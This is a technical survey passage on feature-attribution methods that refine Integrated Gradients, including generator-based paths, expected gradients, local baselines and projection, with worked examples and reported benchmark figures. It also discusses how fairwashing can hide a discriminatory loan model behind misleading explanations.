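Guided IG and Geodesic IG avoid steep gradients, but they don't limit how unusual the inputs along the path can be. A more direct remedy is to bend the path so that it passes only through realistic inputs. Most methods that do this use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data.

### Sending the path through a generator

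The generator is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder E compresses an image into a code, a list of numbers much shorter than the list of pixels, and the decoder D turns a code back into an image. The possible codes make up the latent space.

To explain a classifier f, one first encodes the baseline x' and the input x. One then joins the two codes by a path c(t) in latent space, decodes each point on it into an image γ(t) = D(c(t)), and accumulates the classifier's gradients along these images:

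Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

The second factor is the rate at which pixel i changes along the path. On IG's straight line, this rate is always xᵢ − x'ᵢ, and the formula reduces to IG's.

Suppose the data lie on the unit circle, the baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, 0.71 from its centre. A generator that has learned the circle needs only the angle as its code. The baseline and input have codes 0° and 90°, and the code halfway between them, 45°, decodes to (0.71, 0.71), which is on the circle.

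Enhanced IG, which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2020 in a study of gene splicing, joins the two codes by a straight line. (The half-moons test of Geodesic IG used a version that hops between neighbouring points instead.) Equal steps along such a line can change the image by very unequal amounts, because the decoder stretches some parts of latent space more than others. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, therefore replace the line with a geodesic. They measure a path of codes by how far the decoded image moves:

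L = ∫₀¹ |J(c(t)) · c'(t)| dt

Here J is the decoder's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every number in the code. The shortest path changes the pixels as little as possible in total while staying on the surface of images that the decoder can produce. The formula doesn't include the classifier, so Manifold IG, unlike Geodesic IG, is not designed to avoid steep gradients.

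Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. They measured infidelity, the average squared error in using the attributions to predict how the score responds to large random changes in the image. On the pets, infidelity fell from 7.65 with IG to 1.86 with Manifold IG. They also measured how much the attribution map can change when the image changes slightly, and this fell from 0.87 to 0.17. The flower results were similar.

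They also attacked the explanations by adding faint patterns to a photograph so that its IG map would resemble the map of a different photograph. On the pet photographs, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack (1 means identical) was 0.36 to 0.48 for IG and 0.86 to 0.91 for Manifold IG, depending on the classifier.

These results may be due as much to the VAE as to the path. An encoder tends to discard faint patterns, so Manifold IG partly explains a cleaned-up copy of the attacked photograph. The attacks were also designed against IG, and Zaher and colleagues accept that new ones could target their method. Most importantly, they trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions, so the decoder's images were normal inputs for those classifiers. Someone explaining an existing classifier does not have that advantage.

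Lei and colleagues (2024) build the path with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Partly denoised images are normal inputs for a diffusion model, but they may be unlike anything in the training data of a classifier trained on clean photographs. A path that passes through visibly noisy images would therefore still give the classifier unfamiliar inputs, though of a different kind.

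### Combining a generator with gradient guidance

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, apply Guided IG's rule in latent space. Their method, MA-GIG, starts at the baseline's code and decodes it. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the score changes with each number z in the code:

∂f/∂z = Jᵀ∇f

At each of 200 steps, MA-GIG takes the 5% of these numbers with the smallest absolute rates, moves them part of the way towards their values in the input's code, and decodes the result. Any number that has not reached its final value by the last step jumps to it. Each pixel's attribution is the sum over all steps of its gradient multiplied by its change.

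The printed algorithm does not exclude numbers that have already moved, so it can choose the same ones repeatedly. Numbers whose rates stay large might then move the full distance in the final jump, with a single gradient used for the whole change.

Kim and colleagues compared MA-GIG with other methods on three classifiers and three datasets: 370 pet photographs, 500 flower photographs and 500 from ImageNet. Their main score subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Averaged over the three classifiers, the results were:

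| Method | Uses a generator? | Avoids steep gradients? | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | No | No | 0.416 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| Enhanced IG | Yes | No | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.190 |
| Manifold IG | Yes | No | 0.384 | 0.240 | 0.177 |
| Guided IG | No | Yes | 0.426 | 0.233 | 0.272 |
| MA-GIG | Yes | Yes | 0.495 | 0.299 | 0.308 |

A generator alone did not help. Enhanced IG scored below IG in all nine combinations of classifier and dataset, and Manifold IG did so in eight. The comparison may be unfair to Manifold IG, because Kim and colleagues optimised its path for only two rounds, which may have left it close to the straight latent line. That objection does not apply to Enhanced IG, which needs no optimisation, and its result agrees with the half-moons test.

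The generator helped when used with guidance, and MA-GIG beat Guided IG in all nine combinations. On the flowers, guidance worsened the average in pixel space but improved it in latent space. On ImageNet, most of the gain came from guidance. In a larger test with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and one classifier, Guided IG improved on IG by 0.099, and MA-GIG added another 0.014.

The generator could help by making the images more realistic. As with FRInGe, it could also help by making the maps smoother, because changing one number in the code alters many pixels together. Methods that use no path also remain competitive. Kim and colleagues report that Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's last convolutional layer, beats MA-GIG on ImageNet insertion.

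### How close to the data do these paths stay?

Kim and colleagues measured the images along their path, so readers can check the claim that the path is realistic. They first used LPIPS, which uses a network's internal features to measure how different two images look. On ImageNet, the distance from the current image to the input, averaged along the path, was 0.475 for MA-GIG and 0.665 for Guided IG. MA-GIG's average distance was 27% to 29% lower on each of the three datasets.

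But the distance to the input is not the distance to the manifold. A real photograph of another animal would be far from the input even though it is perfectly realistic, and a path that jumped to the input at once would score almost zero. Kim and colleagues accept that LPIPS is only a proxy, and they added tests that compare the path with a collection of real photographs:

| Measure on ImageNet | Guided IG | MA-GIG |
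|---|---|---|
| Share of path images with features close to those of real photographs (higher is better) | 40% | 57% |
| Distance from the overall distribution of real features (lower is better) | 29.93 | 29.84 |
| Distance to nearby real photographs in the features of CLIP, a separate image model (lower is better) | 0.764 | 0.716 |

MA-GIG's path is clearly closer to real photographs than Guided IG's by the first measure, but 43% of its images still fall outside the region those photographs occupy. The two paths differ by only 0.3% on the second measure. Guided IG's partly assembled images may be stranger than the dimmed photographs on IG's straight line, so these comparisons do not establish that MA-GIG's path is more realistic than the straight line.

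A decoded path may stray from the data. Kim and colleagues prove that their path stays on the data manifold if the autoencoder is perfect, meaning that it reproduces every real image exactly and cannot produce anything else. Real decoders fail the second condition. The Stable Diffusion v1-1 decoder, one of four they tried, builds an image of 256 by 256 pixels from 4,096 numbers, and there is no guarantee that every combination of those numbers decodes to a believable photograph. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some images on MA-GIG's path look like artefacts.

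The codes between two valid codes can be unusual. VAE training encourages codes to follow a normal distribution, so, as in the earlier calculation with 1,000 normal features, a straight line between two typical codes may pass through codes that are much too short. Interpolating along a sphere keeps their length typical. Kim and colleagues tried this and found no consistent improvement, which suggests that length was not the main problem for their decoders.

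The baseline is also a problem. A black image is not a typical photograph, so a path that starts there cannot stay near photographs all the way. Zaher and colleagues found that their VAEs could not reproduce pure black or pure white images, so they added such images to the training data. The decoder could then produce both ends of the path, but its training data still contained little or nothing between a black image and a photograph of a pet.

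### Stepping through observed data points

A path that visits only examples in the dataset avoids invented inputs altogether. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) does this for data whose examples are already linked, such as research papers that cite one another. A graph neural network classifies each item, or node, using the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

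The method picks its baseline from the nodes that are the most links away from the node being explained, and finds all the shortest paths between the two. At each node on a path, it multiplies the gradient, feature by feature, by the difference between the next node's features and the current node's. It sums these products along each path, divides each sum by the path's length, and adds the results across paths. It therefore takes every gradient at a feature vector that occurs in the data.

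Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary completeness fails. They prove what they call path-wise completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the change in the score multiplied by the number of shortest routes. With two such routes, the attributions would add up to twice the change.

Even this holds only for an exact integral, whereas the method sums a few large steps. If the model is f = x² and one step takes the feature from 0 to 1, the gradient at the first node is 0, so the attribution is 0 although the score rises by 1. Adding gradients between the two nodes would correct this, but they would have to be computed at intermediate feature values, which are again fractional inputs. The proof also omits the division by the route's length.

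In four synthetic datasets, the correct explanation was a known pattern of links, such as a circle. Simpson and colleagues measured the overlap between this pattern and the nodes each method highlighted, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored between 0.10 and 0.23, while the best version of IG never exceeded 0.06.

They also set the features of the highlighted nodes to zero and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. For the graph method, it fell by 1.8 percentage points on the citation dataset Pubmed, compared with 0.3 for the best version of IG, and by 1.3 on CiteSeer, compared with 0.4. On Cora, the drop was slightly larger for IG. However, the graph method highlighted about 22% of the nodes on Pubmed, compared with 7% for the best IG version, and zeroing more nodes tends to lower the prediction further.

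### What survives when the path leaves the straight line

Attributions along a decoded path satisfy completeness only if the path starts at the baseline and ends at the input. The path instead runs from the baseline's reconstruction to the input's, so the attributions add up to f(D(E(x))) − f(D(E(x'))). Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 and its reconstruction 0.80, and gives the black baseline image 0.05 and its reconstruction 0.08. The attributions then add up to 0.72, but completeness requires 0.85.

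MA-GIG deals with this by replacing the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and the real photograph. The attributions should then sum to the correct total, but a single gradient at the last step has to account for everything the decoder got wrong about the photograph, such as fine texture. With 200 steps, MA-GIG's gap between the sum of the attributions and the correct total was 10% smaller than Guided IG's on ImageNet and about a third smaller on the other two datasets.

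A feature that the model never uses still gets zero attribution, because its gradient is zero along any path. As with Geodesic IG, a feature that equals its baseline can get nonzero attribution. In this method, that can happen because the decoder may brighten a black pixel partway along the path and then darken it again.

A path that stays near the data loses the link to feature subsets. At each point on IG's path, every feature is present to the degree α. On a decoded path, a pixel's value may fall outside the range between its baseline and real values, and then no fraction describes how much of the pixel is present. Even when all the values stay within range, the order in which features change depends on the data. For example, if the data lie on the curve x₂ = x₁², a path along the data splits the credit in model A into 1/3 and 2/3 instead of equally. Model A is symmetric in the two features,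 so the difference comes entirely from the data.

The generator's errors also become part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues ran MA-GIG with four different VAEs on the same ImageNet classifier. The scores were 0.236, 0.247, 0.260 and 0.271, and the first two are below the 0.254 that Guided IG reached with no generator. The lowest score came from the VAE of the image generator Kandinsky, even though it reproduced the photographs most accurately, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify a good generator. The highest score came from a VAE trained on ImageNet itself, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a match between the generator's training data and the images to be explained matters more.

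A map might describe the decoder better than it describes the classifier. To check, Kim and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights and scored how consistently each method's map changed. MA-GIG scored 0.625, Guided IG 0.308 and IG 0.073. Enhanced IG scored 0.013 and Manifold IG −0.003, so by this test their maps hardly depended on what the classifier had learned. But IG also scored low, and the test covered only one classifier.

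Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build a path from the image alone, partly to avoid depending on a separately trained generator. They split the difference between input and baseline into simple patterns and introduce the strongest first. This removes the generator's errors, but also its information about what a realistic image looks like.

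### Realistic points with undetermined slopes

Even if a perfect generator made every input on the path a typical example from the data, the attributions could still be arbitrary. An example with two features is enough to show why.

If the two features are always equal, all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The models f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 and f = x₁ give the same output everywhere on that line. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the line never leaves the data. The first model's gradient is (0.5, 0.5) at every point, so its attributions are 0.5 and 0.5. The second model's gradient is (1, 0), so its attributions are 1 and 0.

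These are two members of a whole family:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + c · (x₁ − x₂)

The last term is zero on the line, so every value of c gives the same outputs on the data. The attributions are 0.5 + c and 0.5 − c. These match the first model's attributions when c = 0 and the second's when c = 0.5. When c = 1,000, they are 1,000.5 and −999.5.

Unlike in model B, the data here determine the model's values everywhere along the path, but they don't determine its slope across the path. The gradient has a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Moving along the path changes the score only through the first part, which the data determine, so the attributions have the correct total. But each feature's attribution multiplies that feature's gradient by its change, and that gradient also includes a share of the perpendicular part. In this example the perpendicular part is (c, −c),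 which cancels in the sum but remains in the two attributions.

Ordinary training does nothing to remove this part. Suppose we train a linear model by gradient descent, starting from random weights of (0.3, −0.5). The two features are equal in every example, so each update changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays at 0.8. Training ends when the weights add up to 1, at (0.9, 0.1). The path along the data then gives feature 1 nine times as much credit as feature 2, purely because of the starting weights. A penalty on large weights would have led to (0.5, 0.5).

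Real data never lie exactly on a line, which limits the problem. If the two features typically differ by about 0.01, the model with c = 1,000 would be wrong by about 10, and training would correct it. The model with c = 0.5 would differ from the first model by only 0.005. The data therefore rule out extreme slopes but still allow a model in which one feature gets all the credit.

### Washing an unfair model clean

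Someone could exploit this freedom deliberately. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The weights reveal the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income, and adds this term to the score:

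1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes)

The term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and an explanation based on them makes the decision look purely financial.

A realistic path would not expose the bank. A straight line between two applicants keeps taxes at 40% of income at every step. If the applicants differ by 2 in gender (coded as −1 and 1) and by 1 in scaled income, the attributions to the score before its final squashing are 1.8 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. Income and taxes together contribute only 0.1, but the bar chart shows a very large bar for each and a tiny one for gender.

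Anders and colleagues prove that the same trick works on curved manifolds. They assume that the data lie exactly on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional input space. Then, for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, there is another classifier that has the same output at every point of the surface and whose gradient map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

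The proof generalises the term c · (x₁ − x₂). Near the surface, it uses D coordinates, of which d run along the surface and the other D − d are zero on it. Adding a multiple of one of the latter leaves the outputs on the surface unchanged and sets the slope away from it to any desired value. A standard technique then joins the local pieces into a smooth function. After rescaling, each of the d entries that the data determine differs from the target by at most 1, and the rest match it exactly, so the bound is d/D. For images with 1,024 pixels on a 10-dimensional manifold, the bound is about 0.01.

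The theorem covers the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. It does not cover IG, but the experiments do. Anders and colleagues trained networks to imitate the outputs of ordinary image classifiers while also producing explanations shaped like the number 42. The images were handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs from CIFAR10. On test images, the structural similarity between the explanations and the 42 was about 0.8, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One manipulated network gave misleading explanations under the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and IG.

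The experiments did not include a path through a generator. But by the theorem, the manipulator can choose the slopes in directions that leave the surface at every point on it, including along any path that stays on it.

### How much of a real gradient points off the manifold?

This freedom would matter little if the gradients of ordinary networks pointed mostly along the manifold. Bordt and colleagues measured their direction in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. For one dataset, they generated 1,024-pixel images of digits with a VAE, so they knew the 10 directions along the manifold exactly at every image. They then divided the length of each explanation's component along the manifold by the explanation's total length.

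A random pattern would score about 0.10 on these digits, and the gradient of a classifier with more than 99% accuracy scored 0.31. The square of 0.31 is about 0.096, so only about 10% of the gradient's squared length lay along the manifold. The other 90% lay in directions that the data do not determine.

On all six datasets, IG scored higher than the plain gradient at the real image, even though IG takes most of its gradients at blends of the image and the baseline. By this measure, fractional inputs did not make explanations less aligned with the data. But multiplying the gradient by the input, which needs no fractional inputs, gave the highest score on the digits (0.40) and CIFAR10. The multiplication imprints the shape of the image on the map, which may explain part of the improvement in both methods.

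People seem to prefer aligned maps. Bordt and colleagues showed participants 600 pairs of explanations of the same digit and asked which was more structured. Participants chose the better-aligned one 315 times and the other 143 times. This is evidence only about how the maps look, since participants had no way to judge whether a map was faithful to the classifier.

During training, the alignment started no better than random, rose quickly in the early steps, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs that an attacker has slightly altered, prevented the decline and raised the score on the digits to 0.68. Even then, more than half of the squared length lay off the manifold.

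High accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradients align with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that a network can have zero test error while its gradients lie along the manifold for almost half of the examples and perpendicular to it for almost all the rest. The network in their example results from standard training, without any manipulation.

Later work has looked for the conditions under which alignment arises. Zaher and colleagues cite an argument by Srinivas and colleagues (2023) that gradients look meaningful to people when a model is more robust off the manifold than on it. Such a model would have small slopes away from the data, like the member of the family above with c = 0. It would give reasonable attributions on a path along the data, but because of how it was trained, since the path does not reduce those slopes.

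### Removing the undetermined part

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the gradient's projection onto the manifold. Smooth models that give the same outputs on the data all have the same projected gradient. In the two-feature example, the gradient projects to (0.5, 0.5) for every value of c, whether the full gradient is (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or something else.

To find the directions along the manifold, Anders and colleagues fit a flat surface through an image's nearest neighbours in the training set or use the Jacobian of an autoencoder's decoder. The first method worked for images of digits and clothing, but they needed the second for CIFAR10, where it took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the estimation as computationally demanding and difficult for datasets like ImageNet. The projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked similar,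 and training a network specifically to manipulate projected explanations was much less successful.

Projection works well with a path on the manifold. Because the path moves only along the manifold, the part that projection discards contributes nothing to the change in the score, so completeness still holds. If the generator is accurate, the data then determine every attribution along a given path.

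As with conditional Shapley values, the drawback is that features the model does not use can get credit. The model f = x₁ does not use feature 2, but its projected attributions are 0.5 for each feature. In the bank's case, the original model did not use taxes, but projection gives taxes a weight of 0.034. Gender has a weight of 0.9 in both the original and the manipulated model, so an auditor would see the discrimination.

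Projection also depends on the units of measurement, because these determine which directions are perpendicular. Suppose the two equal features are one length recorded twice in centimetres, and someone converts the second to millimetres. The data now lie on the line x₂ = 10x₁. For the model f = x₁, the projected attributions change from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all the credit goes to the feature the model ignores. IG gives 1 and 0 in both cases. The problem is milder for photographs, because pixels all share one scale, but a table that combines income with age has no natural choice of units.

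## Does drawing baselines from the training data solve the problem?

A path through a generator still needs a starting point, and a black image is not a typical photograph. Expected gradients (EG) keeps IG's straight line but starts it from real training examples, so that no single artificial image has to represent missing features. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, mainly as a tool for training better networks.

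### One example and one fraction at a time

EG is the average of the IG attributions over baselines x' drawn from the data distribution D. IG is already an average, because integrating over α from 0 to 1 is the same as averaging over a uniformly random α. The two averages therefore combine into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x' + α(x − x'))], with x' drawn from D and α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

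To estimate this, one draws a training example x' and a fraction, computes the gradient at the corresponding blend of x' and the input x, and multiplies each feature's gradient by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. Averaging k such samples takes k gradient computations, the same as IG with k steps, and avoids computing a full integral for each baseline.

Completeness carries over in a modified form. For each baseline, IG's attributions add up to f(x) − f(x'), so averaging over the baselines gives

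Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x')]

The attributions explain the difference between the score and the model's average output on the data. A finite number of draws satisfies the equation only approximately, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that EG converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples. The reason is clear in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, so one query gives IG exactly, but the EG estimate still varies with the examples drawn. After 200 draws, the standard error of a feature's attribution is about 7% of the feature's coefficient times its standard deviation in the data.

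Models A and B, which agree on all yes-or-no inputs, show what the averaging does. Suppose the four corners are equally common in the training data and the input is (1, 1).

| Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average (EG) | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.25 and 0.5 |

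Both columns add up to 0.75, the output (1) minus the average output (0.25). The models still get different attributions, but the gap is a quarter of what it was with the baseline (0, 0) alone. When the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, completeness gives that feature the whole difference between their outputs, and the data determine both outputs. The attributions can therefore differ only for the baseline (0, 0), from which both features change at once.

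Most baselines differ from the input in two or more features when there are many features. With 20 independent coin flips as features, a random training record differs from the input in at most one feature only about once in 50,000 draws. On nearly every path, the model's outputs at fractional inputs therefore determine how credit is divided among the features that differ.

### What the tests measured

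Erion and colleagues compared EG with IG, the plain gradient and a random ranking on two synthetic datasets, each with 60 features and a label that was a linear function of them. The features were independent in one dataset, while the other included groups of three features with a correlation of 0.99. They scored each method on 18 related metrics, each computed by masking features in order of attribution and measuring the area under the resulting curve. The metrics differ in whether the top features are kept or removed, how negative attributions are treated, and what replaces a masked feature.

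On the correlated data, EG came first on 17 of the 18 metrics, leading IG by 0.1% to 7%. On the metric that keeps the most positive features longest and masks the others with their means, EG scored 3.731, IG 3.667, the gradient 0.096 and the random ranking 0.033. On the independent data, EG led or tied on all 18 metrics.

Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the correlated data. That is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 fair coin tosses, but the metrics are not independent as coin tosses are, because they all score the same attributions on the same 100 test examples. The result also provides little evidence about fractional inputs, because a network that has learned a linear rule well is close to linear, and a linear model's output at a blend of inputs is exactly the same blend of its outputs.

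The attributions on the correlated data settled after 100 to 200 draws, so Erion and colleagues used 200 in the benchmarks. For ImageNet, they show example maps but report no scores. In those maps, EG assigns importance to black pixels that IG leaves blank.

Their larger gains come from adding a penalty to the training loss that pushes the EG attributions towards a chosen pattern, such as similar values for neighbouring pixels. One draw per example is enough because the draws accumulate over training. On CIFAR-10, the smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy on very noisy images but lowered it from 93% to 85% on clean ones. In a study of ten-year survival, they trained networks on only 100 patients at a time and repeated this 200 times. A penalty that favours a few large attributions gave more accurate predictions than the other penalties they tried.

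Those results measure how well the networks predict. A penalty on attributions can improve a network even if the attributions are inaccurate, so the gains are not evidence that EG explains an existing network correctly.

In one test of EG as an explanation, Sturmfels and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, then trained a network on them to over 99% accuracy. EG highlighted the corner, and removing the corner from the test pictures confirmed that the network relied on it. An edge detector's map of the digit looked more convincing but missed the corner entirely.

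They also ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several kinds of baseline, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with averages or blurred values. Training images and uniform random noise both did better than most other baselines. If realistic baselines were the reason for EG's success, training images should have clearly beaten noise. Both methods average over many baselines, and neither is blind to one particular colour.

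### Real ends and double exposures

EG gives credit to features that a fixed baseline of zero misses. It compares a patient whose blood sugar reading is 0 to patients with ordinary readings, so the reading gets credit. A black pixel gets zero credit only from comparisons with training photographs that are black in the same place.

The total is also more reliable. It is the score at the input minus the average score on the data, so computing it doesn't require running the model on an artificial image, whereas IG's total includes the score of a black image.

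The inputs between the baseline and the example are less realistic. The midpoint between a picture of a kitchen and a picture of a toucan looks like a double exposure. EG draws α uniformly, so 80% of its queries contain at least a tenth of each picture. With 1,000 independent normal features, every such blend would have a norm at least four standard deviations below that of a typical example. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that interpolated images lie outside the training distribution without "some strange convexity assumption".

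EG may even have made the path less realistic for photographs, since double exposures are rarer than dim pictures. But when patient measurements rise and fall together, a blend of two patients' measurements usually looks like an ordinary patient's, and an all-zero baseline would be far worse.

### What averaging removes

An attribution map can contain some errors specific to its baseline and others that occur with every baseline. If the baseline-specific errors are independent, averaging 100 maps makes them about ten times smaller but leaves the shared errors unchanged.

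Model C, the gentle slope with a fine ripple, can show either outcome. From the baseline (0, 0), IG gives 3.64 and −2.64. If the training examples fill the square evenly, most baselines lie off the diagonal, and the paths from them cross several ripples whose slopes largely cancel. EG then gives 0.33 and 0.17, close to the 0.25 and 0.25 it would give without the ripple.

If the two features are always equal in the training data, however, every baseline lies on the diagonal and the slope is the same along every path. EG gives 1.82 and −1.32. The total has halved, from 1 to 0.5, because the comparison is now with the average output, but the split between the features is as lopsided as before. Drawing more baselines would only estimate that split more precisely. This is the same problem with slopes across the manifold, and it arises here even though every point on the paths, including the ends,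 is realistic.

It is unclear how much of the error in real networks is shared between baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different fractions of one path tended to point in similar directions. This suggests that some of the noise would survive averaging, though they did not compare gradients between baselines.

### Baselines that resemble the input

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues objected in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) that EG often gives too much credit to the background of a photograph. They support this with example attribution maps, not a measurement, and some of that credit could be correct.

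Suppose pixel x₁ shows the toucan, pixel x₂ would show a rival object, and the score is x₁ − x₂. Half the training pictures are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). For the picture (1, 0), EG gives 0.5 to each pixel. The empty pixel gets credit because the rival appears there in half of the training pictures but not in this one. IG from a black baseline gives the empty pixel nothing. A viewer would probably call credit on an empty patch of background a mistake, although it correctly reflects how this picture differs from the average one.

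Yang and colleagues propose Local Path Integration (LPI), which draws baselines only from the input's own neighbourhood. They run the network on the training images, record its scores before the softmax, and group images with similar scores into clusters, which serve as the neighbourhoods. They then divide each neighbourhood into smaller clusters and keep the image nearest the centre of each, weighted by the smaller cluster's size. To explain a new image, LPI finds the image's neighbourhood and applies EG's procedure to the baselines from there.

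Yang and colleagues start from a model with two linear pieces. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, IG attributes 2.5 to feature 1 and 3.5 to feature 2 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). They find this misleading because 3x₁ + x₂ applies at both inputs and weights feature 1 three times as heavily as feature 2. They want an attribution to depend only on which linear piece contains the input, and they argue that a baseline from the same piece achieves this.

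Drawing baselines from the training data does not fully solve the problem. The point (3, 2) lies in the same linear piece as (4, 4), but using it as the baseline gives attributions of 3 and 2, not a ratio of 3 to 1, because the distance each feature moves still matters. And if the whole path lies in one linear piece, the gradient is constant along it, so a single gradient at the real input would give the same attributions without any fractional query. Saturation then returns as well, since every attribution is zero if the score is flat around the input.

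LPI avoids this extreme because its neighbourhoods are very broad. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues used nine neighbourhoods with one network and seven with the other, an average of more than 100 classes per neighbourhood. Images with similar scores can also differ in every pixel. LPI's paths are therefore still cross-fades between two different photographs, and the credit is still divided among as many features as before.

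They tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, allowing each path method 20 gradients or steps per image. Adversarial Gradient Integration, another method in the comparison, starts from an image altered to fool the network.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
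| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Gradient at the input | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores for deletion. LPI beat the other path methods in every column, but on ResNet-34 the plain gradient had by far the best deletion score, and it queries no blends. LPI's lead over EG is clear on insertion, but its deletion leads of 0.005 and 0.002 are negligible. On deletion, replacing the black baseline with training images therefore made much more difference than choosing which training images to use. IG's scores need some caution because 20 steps leave a large numerical error, and on ResNet-34 its deletion score is worse than a random order's.

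On ResNet-34, LPI with five samples also outperformed EG with 20. EG improved as the number of samples grew, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a better chance of drawing neighbours of the input. Drawing more samples also reduces sampling error, which would produce the same improvement.

A local baseline also changes what the attribution explains. Suppose the toucan score before the softmax is 12 for this image, and averages 0 over all training images and 5 over the image's neighbourhood. EG then divides 12 points among the pixels, while LPI divides 7. If the neighbours are mostly birds, LPI explains why the network classified the image as a toucan rather than another bird, and the features that mark it as a bird may get little credit.

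### Counting some baselines more than others

Instead of discarding distant baselines, Hentschel proposes in a 2026 working paper to keep all baselines and weight each by how neutral the model's prediction for it is. But neutrality alone cannot settle the choice of baseline. Schut and colleagues tried five baselines on a picture of a toucan, and the resulting maps differed even though all five baselines were neutral by the usual criterion.

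Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, weight each baseline according to the attribution map it produces. They mask the pixels that the map ranks highest and count how many it takes to reduce the score to a set fraction of its original value. The baseline's weight is inversely proportional to that count. If it takes 1,000 pixels for one baseline and 4,000 for another, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The attributions then add up to f(x) minus the weighted average of the baseline outputs.

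This lowered the deletion score by 19% to 36% on seven image networks, compared with equal weights. On ResNet101, for example, it fell from 0.057 to 0.037. The improvement is partly circular, because maps that do well at deletion get larger weights and the test also measures deletion. A separate overlap score also improved, rising by 6% to 19%.

Tran and colleagues call the equally weighted version expected gradients, but their baselines were black, white, two constant colours taken from the photograph, and two images of random noise. Their results are therefore weak evidence about baselines drawn from training data. In any case, weighting the paths changes how much each one counts but not the inputs along it.

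### Training the model on the blends

All these methods take the model as given and look for better places to query it. One can also train the model to expect the blends. Mixup, a training technique that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, does so for its own reasons, chiefly to make networks generalise better. In the form that *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) describes, each step takes two training examples and feeds the network the blend

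λx + (1 − λ)x'

The loss is blended in the same proportions, with weight λ on the loss for the label of x and 1 − λ on the loss for the label of x'. With one-hot labels, a blend of 70% toucan and 30% kitchen should get a probability of 0.7 for toucan. EG queries inputs of this kind. Erion and colleagues also borrow mixup's shortcut of pairing examples within a training batch, so that each serves as a baseline for the others.

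The match depends on how mixup chooses λ. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) describes the original recipe, which draws λ from a Beta distribution with two equal parameters. If both are 1, λ is uniform, like EG's α. If both are 0.2, only about a third of the blends contain at least a tenth of each example, compared with 80% of EG's queries. The network then trains on far fewer inputs from the middle of the path.

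As *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) puts it, mixup encourages a model to give interpolated outputs for interpolated inputs. If a network did this perfectly, its score along the line would be λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(x'). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x) − f(x'), at every blend

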